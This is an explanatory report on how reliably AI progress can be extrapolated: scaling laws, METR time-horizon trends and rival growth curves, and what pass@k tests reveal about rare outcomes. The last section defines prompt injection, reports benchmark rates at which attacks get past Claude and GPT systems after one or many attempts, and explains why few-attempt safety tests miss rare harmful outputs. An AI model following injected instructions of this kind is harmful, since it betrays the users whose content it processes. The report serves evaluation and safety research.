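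The guarantee covers only curves within the chosen law and parameter limits. Computation can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. For the three-parameter law in the synthetic example, computing each limit took less than a minute. For the five-parameter law, certifying ranges at the necessary precision exceeded the computing budget, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from ordinary local search.

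### Small experiments and the unstable floor

Mlodozeniec and Frei treat each record as fixed, although repeating the same training runs would give slightly different losses. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined this second source of uncertainty by fitting scaling laws to independent samples, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the floor and their long-range forecasts varied widely.

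They also found that small systems follow a scaling law only after thorough tuning of settings such as the learning rate. With 4 random combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger systems are less sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore distorts the smallest runs most, which are the ones a forecaster can most easily do.

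The unstable floor can change which network design is predicted to perform better at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a network's normalization layers, which keep its internal signals at a steady scale. Putting them before each main operation worked better at every size tested. The fitted laws predicted that the other design would eventually overtake it if each design had its own floor, but not if the two shared one. Both ways of fitting forecast the held-out size about equally well, so the validation run didn't settle which prediction was right.

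### Long-range forecasts that succeeded

Some long-range forecasts of loss have been very accurate. Before a run of 10^23 FLOPs, the Delphi team recorded a forecast made using 1/300 of the run's computation. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss, according to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the smaller systems. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small runs and predicted, to within 1%, the loss of five later runs with up to 113 times as much computation.

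These results are consistent with the wide ranges above, partly because they measure error in loss rather than computation. Loss changes slowly at large scales, so a small error in loss can correspond to a large error in computation. In the example with the floor of 1.7, a 1% error in loss at a million units corresponds to a factor of about two in computation. Delphi's 0.2% error would correspond to only about 15%.

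Delphi also used one training recipe at every scale, so little changed between runs apart from their size, but the choice of fit still mattered. *Meta Models* (2026) compared forecasts for Delphi's seven held-out runs, all larger than the runs used for fitting. The standard Chinchilla fit was off by 0.149 nats on average, the Delphi team's own forecast by 0.018, and a method that learned to correct the Chinchilla fit by 0.009. The small runs were enough for a good forecast, but the usual law and fitting method did not produce one.

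### Laws with breaks

On some tasks, performance improves slowly and then suddenly speeds up, or even gets worse before it gets better. The standard law can't describe either pattern. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible form. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

The measure y might be loss or an error rate, and x might be computation or data. The part of y above the floor, a, shrinks with exponent c₀ when x is much smaller than d, because the factor in brackets is then close to 1, and with exponent c₀ + c₁ when x is much larger than d. The parameter f sets how gradual the change in exponent is. Each further break multiplies the expression by another such factor and adds three parameters.

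The broken law extrapolated better than each of four simpler forms on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended it to several inputs at once, such as network size, data and training steps. The new form extrapolated best on 61% of image tasks and 89% of language tasks.

The full unified law did better than the three stripped-down versions in the comparison because it builds in more assumptions about how performance behaves, for example that performance levels off when one input runs short. Greater flexibility doesn't explain its success, since all four versions are equally flexible in the sense that, given enough breaks, they can approximate any continuous positive curve over a limited range.

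But suppose a break occurs well beyond the data, at 100 times the largest run, and raises the exponent by 0.1. If the break is sharp (f = 0.2), it changes the loss above the floor at the largest run by about two parts in a trillion. If it is gradual (f = 1), the change is 0.1%, still too small to notice in most records. At 10,000 times the largest run, either break makes the loss above the floor 37% lower than it would be without the break.

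Caballero and colleagues found this limit in a puzzle where a small network must learn which 4 of 40 inputs determine the answer. Such networks make no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. The unified law still extrapolated their later improvement accurately, because the fitted results came close enough to the break. Even in a simulation without noise, the law could extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted points were near it.

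### From loss to performance on tasks

Safety thresholds describe what systems can do, so even with a perfect forecast of loss, a developer would not know when a system will cross one. To get from loss to capability, forecasters often first predict the loss, or a related quantity such as the probability a system assigns to a known correct answer, and then use a second curve, usually S-shaped, to convert it into a score.

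For the first step, the Delphi team used measures that improved smoothly even below about 10^21 FLOPs, where scores stayed near chance. For the second, it fitted the S-shaped curve to systems from outside the suite. This is a sensible way to learn from systems that fail a test, but it assumes that a given probability corresponds to the same score in the new system as in those other systems.

Small errors in the first step can become large ones in the second. Suppose a score rises from 10% to 90% as the loss on a set of answers falls from 0.6 to 0.5 bits per byte. Halfway up the curve, a 2% error in predicted loss then moves the forecast by about 12 percentage points. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found this kind of sensitivity when it applied the two-step method to Delphi's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The S-shaped curve fitted well, but holding out more of the large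 systems made the forecasts of both loss and score inaccurate.

The relationship between loss and performance is more dependable when the training data stay the same. In small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that systems with equal loss scored similarly on a few simple tasks, whichever of the two network designs they used. A developer can therefore choose the better design without predicting any scores. But a safety forecaster needs to know what a system can do at a loss that no system has yet reached, which the finding doesn't show.

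For many tasks, loss is a poor guide to performance at larger scales. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Some patterns also depended on the set-up. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training data seemed better for a task.

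These 46 tasks come from one study, so 39% isn't an estimate for tasks in general. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites better results under controlled conditions, where accuracy often follows a simple curve as training computation increases. It also notes that instruction tuning and other later training can shift performance substantially without changing the computation used in the main training run. A curve fitted before this later training may therefore mispredict the released system's performance.

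Part of the problem may be that average loss discards too much information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the assumption that one average can predict performance on every task, and instead uses the losses on individual tokens and the system's earlier scores. Another option is to measure loss on the task itself, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that smoother measures of this kind need a closed set of answers, such as the options on a multiple-choice test. Breaking into a computer network usually has no such set, because there are many ways to succeed and a system may find one that the evaluators didn't think to include.

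## Rival growth curves fitted to the time-horizon record

Time horizons measure AI capabilities more directly than loss does. METR has estimated them for systems going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and plotted them against release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means exponential growth. Forecasters have extended that line to predict when AI systems will handle projects that take people months or years. Other curves fit the same points about as well, but some reach those levels years earlier and others never reach them.

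### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long its test tasks take people. Its January 2026 task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 software tasks, ranging from fact lookups to projects that take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. About four software engineers typically attempt each task, and METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's human time. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate instead.

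Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂ t,

where p is the system's probability of completing a task with human time t. The number a reflects the system's overall ability, and b sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the t for which log₂ t = a/b. If a system has a horizon of 4 hours and b is 0.7, it completes 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks.

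METR also reports an 80% horizon, which it reads off the same curve and which is 61 minutes in the example. METR (2026) warned in a January research note that this is not an independent measurement, because the whole curve has only two parameters. If the developer's next system did better on long tasks, so that its 50% horizon rose to 5 hours and b fell to 0.5, its 80% horizon would drop to 44 minutes, even if it were no worse at short tasks. A more flexible curve would avoid this, but METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

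METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the 50% horizons against release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the linear trend is a finding about the data and isn't built into the formula. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. After the January update, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

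### Gaps in the record

The best systems now complete most of METR's tasks, which makes their horizons hard to estimate. As Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains, METR needs tasks that a system can do and harder ones that it can't, so that the two together bracket its ability. Lee lists some of METR's estimates, from which we can calculate a doubling time for each step:

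| System | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The latest doubling time is too uncertain to rule out the original seven-month trend, even though the record looks like steady acceleration. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. Even if the figure for GPT-5 were exact, the last doubling time could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.3 months.

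As systems reach the hardest tasks in the set, small choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that discourages extreme parameter values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

Repeating a task adds less information than it would if attempts were independent. In that case, METR's fitted curves would imply that a system succeeds every time or fails every time on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the actual figure is 83%, so a second attempt at a task usually has the same result as the first.

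The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. A statistician who works with METR wrote in early 2026 that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times measured from people completing them. The statistician also recalled hearing that about 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time, on a set of tasks that had both.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time is more stable because multiplying every human time by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR recruits stronger engineers for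 harder tasks, it understates how long those tasks would take an ordinary engineer. If each doubling of recorded time corresponded to 1.2 doublings of an ordinary engineer's time, a four-month doubling time would become 3.3 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more of METR's data.

Some systems are missing from the record. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip a release or publish its estimate long afterwards. When it moved to the larger task set, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the best systems to affect the trend. METR then kept adding systems to its chart until May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview. The next major update came on November 20.

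That update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. There is less evidence for work that needs judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 had still moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

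### Four growth shapes

In February 2026, Jonas Moss tested how much the forecasts depend on METR's choice of a straight line. Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* replaces METR's two stages with a single statistical model, of a kind that educational testers use to compare students. Every AI system has an ability, every task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount, because tasks of equal length aren't equally hard. Ability follows a curve over release dates, for which Moss tried four shapes:

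- linear, which means exponential growth of the time horizon
- quadratic, which means that growth speeds up
- a power law, which can speed up or slow down
- an S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Moss compared them with a score that estimates how well each would predict results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as an equally good fit. The forecasts differed much more:

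| Shape | 95% interval for a one-month horizon | 95% interval for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| S-shaped | Almost never reaches it | Almost never reaches it |

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, associates the 125-year level with AI systems that can automate coding. Each interval in the table assumes that its curve has the correct shape. A forecaster who finds the first three curves plausible has to allow for any date from July 2028 to October 2033 or, if the S-shaped curve also seems plausible, for AI never reaching that level. The score can't show which shape is correct, because it only tests interpolation.

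Moss also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity, meaning that ability becomes infinite on a particular date. Fitting the curve hardly changed the probabilities initially assumed for that date. The record therefore contains almost no information about the date, and a forecast of it would only have repeated the assumption.

A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2, and expected the linear shape and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the full period best. A longer record should make curvature easier to detect, but when Moss refitted the shapes to all the data, their scores differed by at most about 3 points, even less than before. Adding the older systems showed a kink in the trend around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, that a single smooth curve does not fit well. Moss did not try a line with one bend, and doubts that systems from before the kink have much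 value for forecasting. Deciding whether to include them requires an assumption about whether the same process has driven progress throughout.

The reanalysis started a separate argument about 80% horizons. An 80% horizon can mean the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80% on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, or on randomly chosen tasks of that length. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50% but different ones at 80%, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss got 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, while METR had reported about 15 minutes.

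A METR researcher replied that METR's method comes closer to the random-task definition, because it fits the curve to all the tasks of each length. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR computes the horizon for a typical task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suggested that Moss's figures were low partly because Moss's model treats errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The disagreement matters to a developer who needs 80% reliability. In Moss's linear forecast, the average date for a one-month horizon is February 2029 under one definition and October 2030 under the other.

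### How hard each doubling is

The AI Futures Project makes the curvature of the trend an explicit parameter in its forecasts, which says how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. A simplified version, in calendar time, shows how much can depend on it. Suppose the best system has a horizon of 16 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and every later doubling takes r times as long as the previous one. Then n doublings take

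4·(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months,

or simply 4n months if r = 1. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, it takes 13.9 doublings to get from 16 hours to 125 years.

| r | Time until the horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 4.6 years |
| 1.1 | 9.2 years |

If r is less than 1, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − r) months, so the curve reaches infinity in finite time. With r = 0.9, this takes 40 months.

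The record barely constrains r, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If horizons doubled six times over the past two years, each doubling could have taken four months (r = 1), or the doubling time could have shortened from 4.5 months to 3.5 (r = 0.95). The two curves meet at the start and end of the period, and the accelerating one is never more than 15% lower in between. That gap is small compared with the measurement uncertainty, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of twelve. But the next 13.9 doublings would take 34 months on the accelerating curve and 56 on the steady one.

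Forecasters therefore choose r largely by argument. One reason to put it below 1 is that a system able to finish a one-year project probably needs few new skills to finish a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require several. AI systems that speed up research would also shorten later doublings. An argument for a higher r is that each doubling might need a larger increase in computation than the last, and the supply of chips and electricity may not keep up.

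### The S-shaped curve and later results

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued in February 2026 that growth may already be slowing. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* they fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on June 6, 2025. METR had also fitted such a curve but placed the inflection point far in the future.

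METR fitted its curve by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. On the logarithmic scale, missing by a factor of two counts the same for every system. On the plain scale, errors on the latest systems count most, because their horizons are longest. An error of 50% on a horizon of 4 minutes is only 2 minutes, but an error of 10% on a horizon of 160 minutes is 16 minutes, which counts 64 times as much after squaring. The S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27 on the plain scale, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR didn't fit its curve to minimise error on that scale, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

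Later results count against this curve. A curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a horizon of about 3 hours, so if the curve passes near GPT-5, its ceiling is at most about 6 hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although the interval extends slightly below 6. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Claude Mythos Preview later completed some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours, and included METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy.

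The original exponential also did badly, in the opposite direction. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend. Within weeks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already half that. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours in November 2025, and extending the old trend from there would have given about 9 hours by May.

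Ge and colleagues also proposed a curve that multiplies two S-shaped curves. One represents the basic abilities of AI systems and passed its inflection point in November 2024. The other represents reasoning and was forecast to reach its inflection point in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so results up to May could not distinguish between the two. METR added no new systems to its chart for the next six months, when the forecasts began to diverge. The exponential growth in the November update is evidence against a plateau.

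Continued growth does not refute the idea that progress is a product of S-shaped curves, because Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrived. They prove that when S-shaped curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together, the logarithm of the product rises less steeply after each inflection point and levels off after the last. A proponent could therefore explain continued growth by adding another curve, perhaps for AI-assisted research. The forecast then depends on how often breakthroughs come, which Ge and colleagues say can be judged only from knowledge of the field.

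*METR Time Horizons* gives a related explanation but a milder forecast. It attributes the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning systems. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Developers could check this explanation against their own spending before any slowdown appears.

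### What the vertical axis measures

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on results from 26 systems. They replaced the logarithm in the formula with a flexible curve f, which can only rise and is the same for every system:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·f(log₂ t).

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were, on average, almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

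To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Their curves scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The versions almost coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch doesn't change current estimates much. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

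Their second model, which also gives each task its own difficulty, assigns each system an ability score on a scale with no natural unit. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the model's own time horizons do. The straight line on METR's chart may therefore describe steady growth in ability, which METR's formula converts into minutes at an approximate rate.

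The old task set has few or no tasks longer than 30 hours from which to estimate how difficulty relates to human time. Suppose ability grows by one unit every four months, and difficulty rises by one unit each time human time doubles, up to 32 hours. If difficulty rises by two units per doubling after that, the horizon will take eight months to double. If it rises by half a unit, the horizon will double every two months, even though ability grows at the same steady rate in both cases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the roughly linear relationship to hold for longer tasks, and sketch a hypothetical curve with new flat and steep stretches beyond one day.

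Without an assumption about f beyond 30 hours, a forecast in months or years of human time is not identified, and more results on the existing tasks would not change that. Longer tasks can supply the missing information, but someone has to measure how long they take people, and an expert would need a year to complete a one-year task.

### Horizons on real work

Outside a test, the time a task takes humans may also relate differently to its difficulty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate the length of research task that AI systems can handle in practice. Naam also says the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

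*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports success rates for the company's agents on research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished systems.

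We can estimate rough horizons from these figures by fitting METR's logistic curve to the two success rates for each month. We treat the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the logarithmic midpoints of the two ranges. The 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below METR's figures for the best systems, but the horizon doubles every five months, only slightly slower than METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the success rate falls more gradually with task length in October than in March.

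On this calculation, the dispute is partly about which success rate to use. The 50% figures suggest that performance on real work lags behind performance on METR's tests by a large but fairly stable factor, while the 80% figures support Naam's claim of a widening gap. The calculation is fragile, especially at 80%. Two results determine each curve exactly, which leaves no data to check the fit, and both 80% horizons are far below the shortest tasks in the data. The mix of tasks may also have changed between March and October.

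### Internal systems as new data points

In November, results from unreleased systems helped to distinguish between two readings of Anthropic's capabilities index. The company had first treated a rise in the scores as a one-time jump and later as a change of slope. These are hard to tell apart at first because the first system after the change fits both readings, and the difference grows with each later system. Suppose scores used to rise by 1 point with each new system, and then one system gains 2. After a one-time jump, the next two systems will be 3 and 4 points above the old level. If the slope has doubled, they will be 4 and 6 points above it.

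METR spent August 12 to October 29 inside Anthropic and published its findings on November 5. Its data included three internal systems better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors). With these systems included, the time-horizon trend line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. The public systems alone were consistent with a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, but thezvi judges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal ones rule this out.

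METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to the unreleased systems. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's systems were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

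That ratio depends on its baseline period. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more exceptional than it is. METR also noted that the index consists of easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

Three more data points can distinguish a jump from a steeper slope, but they can't show how long the steeper slope will last, which depends on its cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI systems in research. If that is right, better systems should speed up research further and the curve should keep bending upwards. METR also thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If those were one-off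 advances, their contribution may fade.

METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check this part of the argument because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

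## What repeated trials reveal about rare outcomes

Developers also need forecasts about systems that already exist. An evaluator may test a system a few thousand times before its release, and the public may then use it billions of times. The input to such a forecast is the number of attempts, and the tested range ends at the number the evaluator could run.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that a system succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks in a test. It comes from tests of programming ability, where one working program is enough. In safety tests, a "success" may be a harmful output, so a lower pass@k is better. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system will read. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got past Claude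 Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Success rates still rise with repeated attempts on newer systems. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a rate of 3.1% for one attempt against GPT 5.6 Sol and 20.0% within 15 attempts. The rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% within 15 attempts.

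The success rate for a single attempt doesn't determine the rates for repeated attempts. With an independent 4.7% chance of success on each attempt against Opus 4.5, attackers would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% of the time within 100. The actual rates rose more slowly, which would happen if some cases were much easier to attack than others.

### One or two attempts per task

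Suppose a system gets one attempt at each of many tasks and succeeds at half of them. It might have a 0.5 probability of success on every task, or it might always succeed at half the tasks and never at the other half. The results look the same either way, however many tasks the evaluator adds, but pass@2 is 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

A second attempt at each task settles pass@2, because the two attempts often disagree in the first case and never in the second. But it leaves pass@3 open. Suppose that both attempts succeed on 35% of tasks, both fail on another 35%, and the two differ on the remaining 30%. Two quite different sets of tasks would produce exactly these results:

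| | 2/7 of tasks always succeed, the rest 30% of the time | 2/7 of tasks never succeed, the rest 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 65% | 65% |
| pass@3 | 75.5% | 69.5% |
| pass@10 | 98% | 71% |
| pass@100 | 100% | 71% |

Any set of tasks with the same two-attempt results has a pass@3 between these two values. Let q be the probability that an attempt at a given task fails. The expression q(q − 0.7)² is never negative, so its average over the tasks isn't either. The average of q is 0.5 and the average of q² is 0.35, so multiplying out the expression shows that the average of q³ is at least 0.245. Pass@3 is 1 minus that average, so it is at most 75.5%. The expression (1 − q)(q − 0.3)² gives the lower limit in the same way.

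Statisticians call this approach partial identification. They work out which features of the unknown distribution the data determine, then find the highest and lowest values of the target among all distributions with those features. These two values are the ends of the identified range.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) applies the method to majority voting, where a system answers a yes-or-no question several times and the most common answer wins. Two answers per question are enough to determine the accuracy of a three-answer vote to within 12.5 percentage points. With unlimited answers, the range of possible accuracies can be almost 100 points wide, so a narrow range for a few attempts does not imply a narrow range for many.

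### The moment theorem

Singh and Singh (2026) prove the general result for pass@k in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. They assume each task has its own success probability p, drawn at random from an unknown distribution. The system makes n independent attempts at each task, and the evaluator counts the tasks with each number of successes, from 0 to n.

The j-th moment of the distribution is the average of p^j over tasks, which is also the probability that j attempts at a random task all succeed. Singh and Singh show that the counts identify the first n moments and contain no other information about the distribution. The counts therefore identify pass@k for every k up to n. For every larger k, two distributions can produce the same counts but different values of pass@k. Adding tasks makes estimates of the first n moments more precise, but identifying the next moment requires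 more attempts per task.

The first half of the proof needs only the formula for the probability of c successes in n attempts,

C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c of the n attempts. This is a polynomial in p of degree n. With unlimited tasks, the counts reveal the average of each of these n + 1 polynomials. Every polynomial of degree n or less is a combination of them, so the counts also reveal the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. The probability of no success in k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which has degree k. The counts therefore determine it when k is at most n, but it involves unknown higher moments when k is larger.

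The higher moments can vary while the first n stay fixed. Singh and Singh start with success probabilities p spread evenly between 0 and 1. They then add to this even density a small multiple of a Legendre polynomial of degree n + 1, a wavy curve that averages to zero when multiplied by any polynomial of degree n or less. This leaves the probability of each success count in n attempts unchanged, but it changes the average of (1 − p)^k, the probability of no success in k attempts, for every k above n. With n = 16 and a multiple of 0.8, the probability of no success in 1,000 attempts falls from 0.100% to 0.041%.

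A second construction, which replaces the even spread with a few probabilities chosen to have the same first n moments, produces much larger differences. For three attempts per task, two probabilities are enough: half the tasks succeed 21.1% of the time and half 78.9%. Under both distributions, a quarter of tasks have no successes, a quarter have one, a quarter have two and a quarter have three. But the probability of no success in 100 attempts is about 1% with the even spread and about one in 40 billion with the two-point version. The even spread includes arbitrarily hard tasks, so its probability of no success in k attempts is 1/(k + 1), while that of the two-point version shrinks exponentially as k grows.

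In exceptional cases, only one distribution fits the first n moments. For instance, if two attempts at the same task always agree, every success probability must be 0 or 1, and pass@k is the same for every k. More generally, 16 attempts per task would determine the whole distribution if the tasks had at most eight different success probabilities. But an evaluator can't identify such a case from the results alone, because a task with no successes so far may still have a small positive success probability.

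The theorem also depends on how the evaluator collects data. If attempts at a task influence one another, or if the evaluator gives harder tasks more attempts, the counts carry different information. The theorem applies to a pool of tasks drawn at random. On a fixed benchmark, an evaluator can eventually learn each task's success probability, but only by making more attempts per task.

### A test with 10,000 attempts per task

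To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used public data from Brown and colleagues, who had Llama 3 systems attempt each of several hundred problems 10,000 times. They treated the observed success rates as the true ones and calculated what an evaluator could conclude about 1,000 attempts at a task from only 16 or 64 attempts per task, given unlimited tasks of the same kind. The table gives the probability of no success in 1,000 attempts for two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM8K) and one of programming problems (CodeContests).

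| Problems and system | All 10,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8 billion parameters | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70 billion parameters | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70 billion parameters | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70 billion parameters | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

With 16 attempts per task, the ends of the range for the probability of no success differ by a factor of 1.5 for CodeContests and more than 2,600 for the larger system on MATH. If success meant a harmful output, an evaluator would probably care more about pass@1,000, which could be anywhere from 22% to 50% for CodeContests.

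Tasks with success probabilities roughly between 1/k and 1/n tend to fail in all n test attempts but succeed at least once in k later attempts. A task with a 0.5% success probability has only an 8% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a 99% chance in 1,000. If success means a harmful output, the model would usually look harmless in a 16-attempt safety test and then almost certainly produce a harmful output under heavy use.

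The width of the range depends on more than the number of such tasks. On GSM8K, one problem was solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, and every other problem was solved more than 20% of the time. Nearly all the failures at 1,000 attempts come from that one problem, and 64 attempts per task are enough to distinguish it so clearly from the rest that the range is almost a single point. Singh and Singh also invented sets of 128 tasks that differed only in how easy the 119 easy ones were. The probability of no success in 1,000 attempts was the same in every set, but with 64 attempts per task, the relative width of the range varied by a factor of more than 10^16.

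The narrow ranges at 64 attempts assume that the evaluator knows the counts perfectly. The figures for CodeContests also depend on the success probability assigned to the 87 of 140 problems that had no success in 10,000 attempts. The chance of no success in 1,000 attempts is 71% if that probability is exactly zero and 68% if it is given a small positive value.

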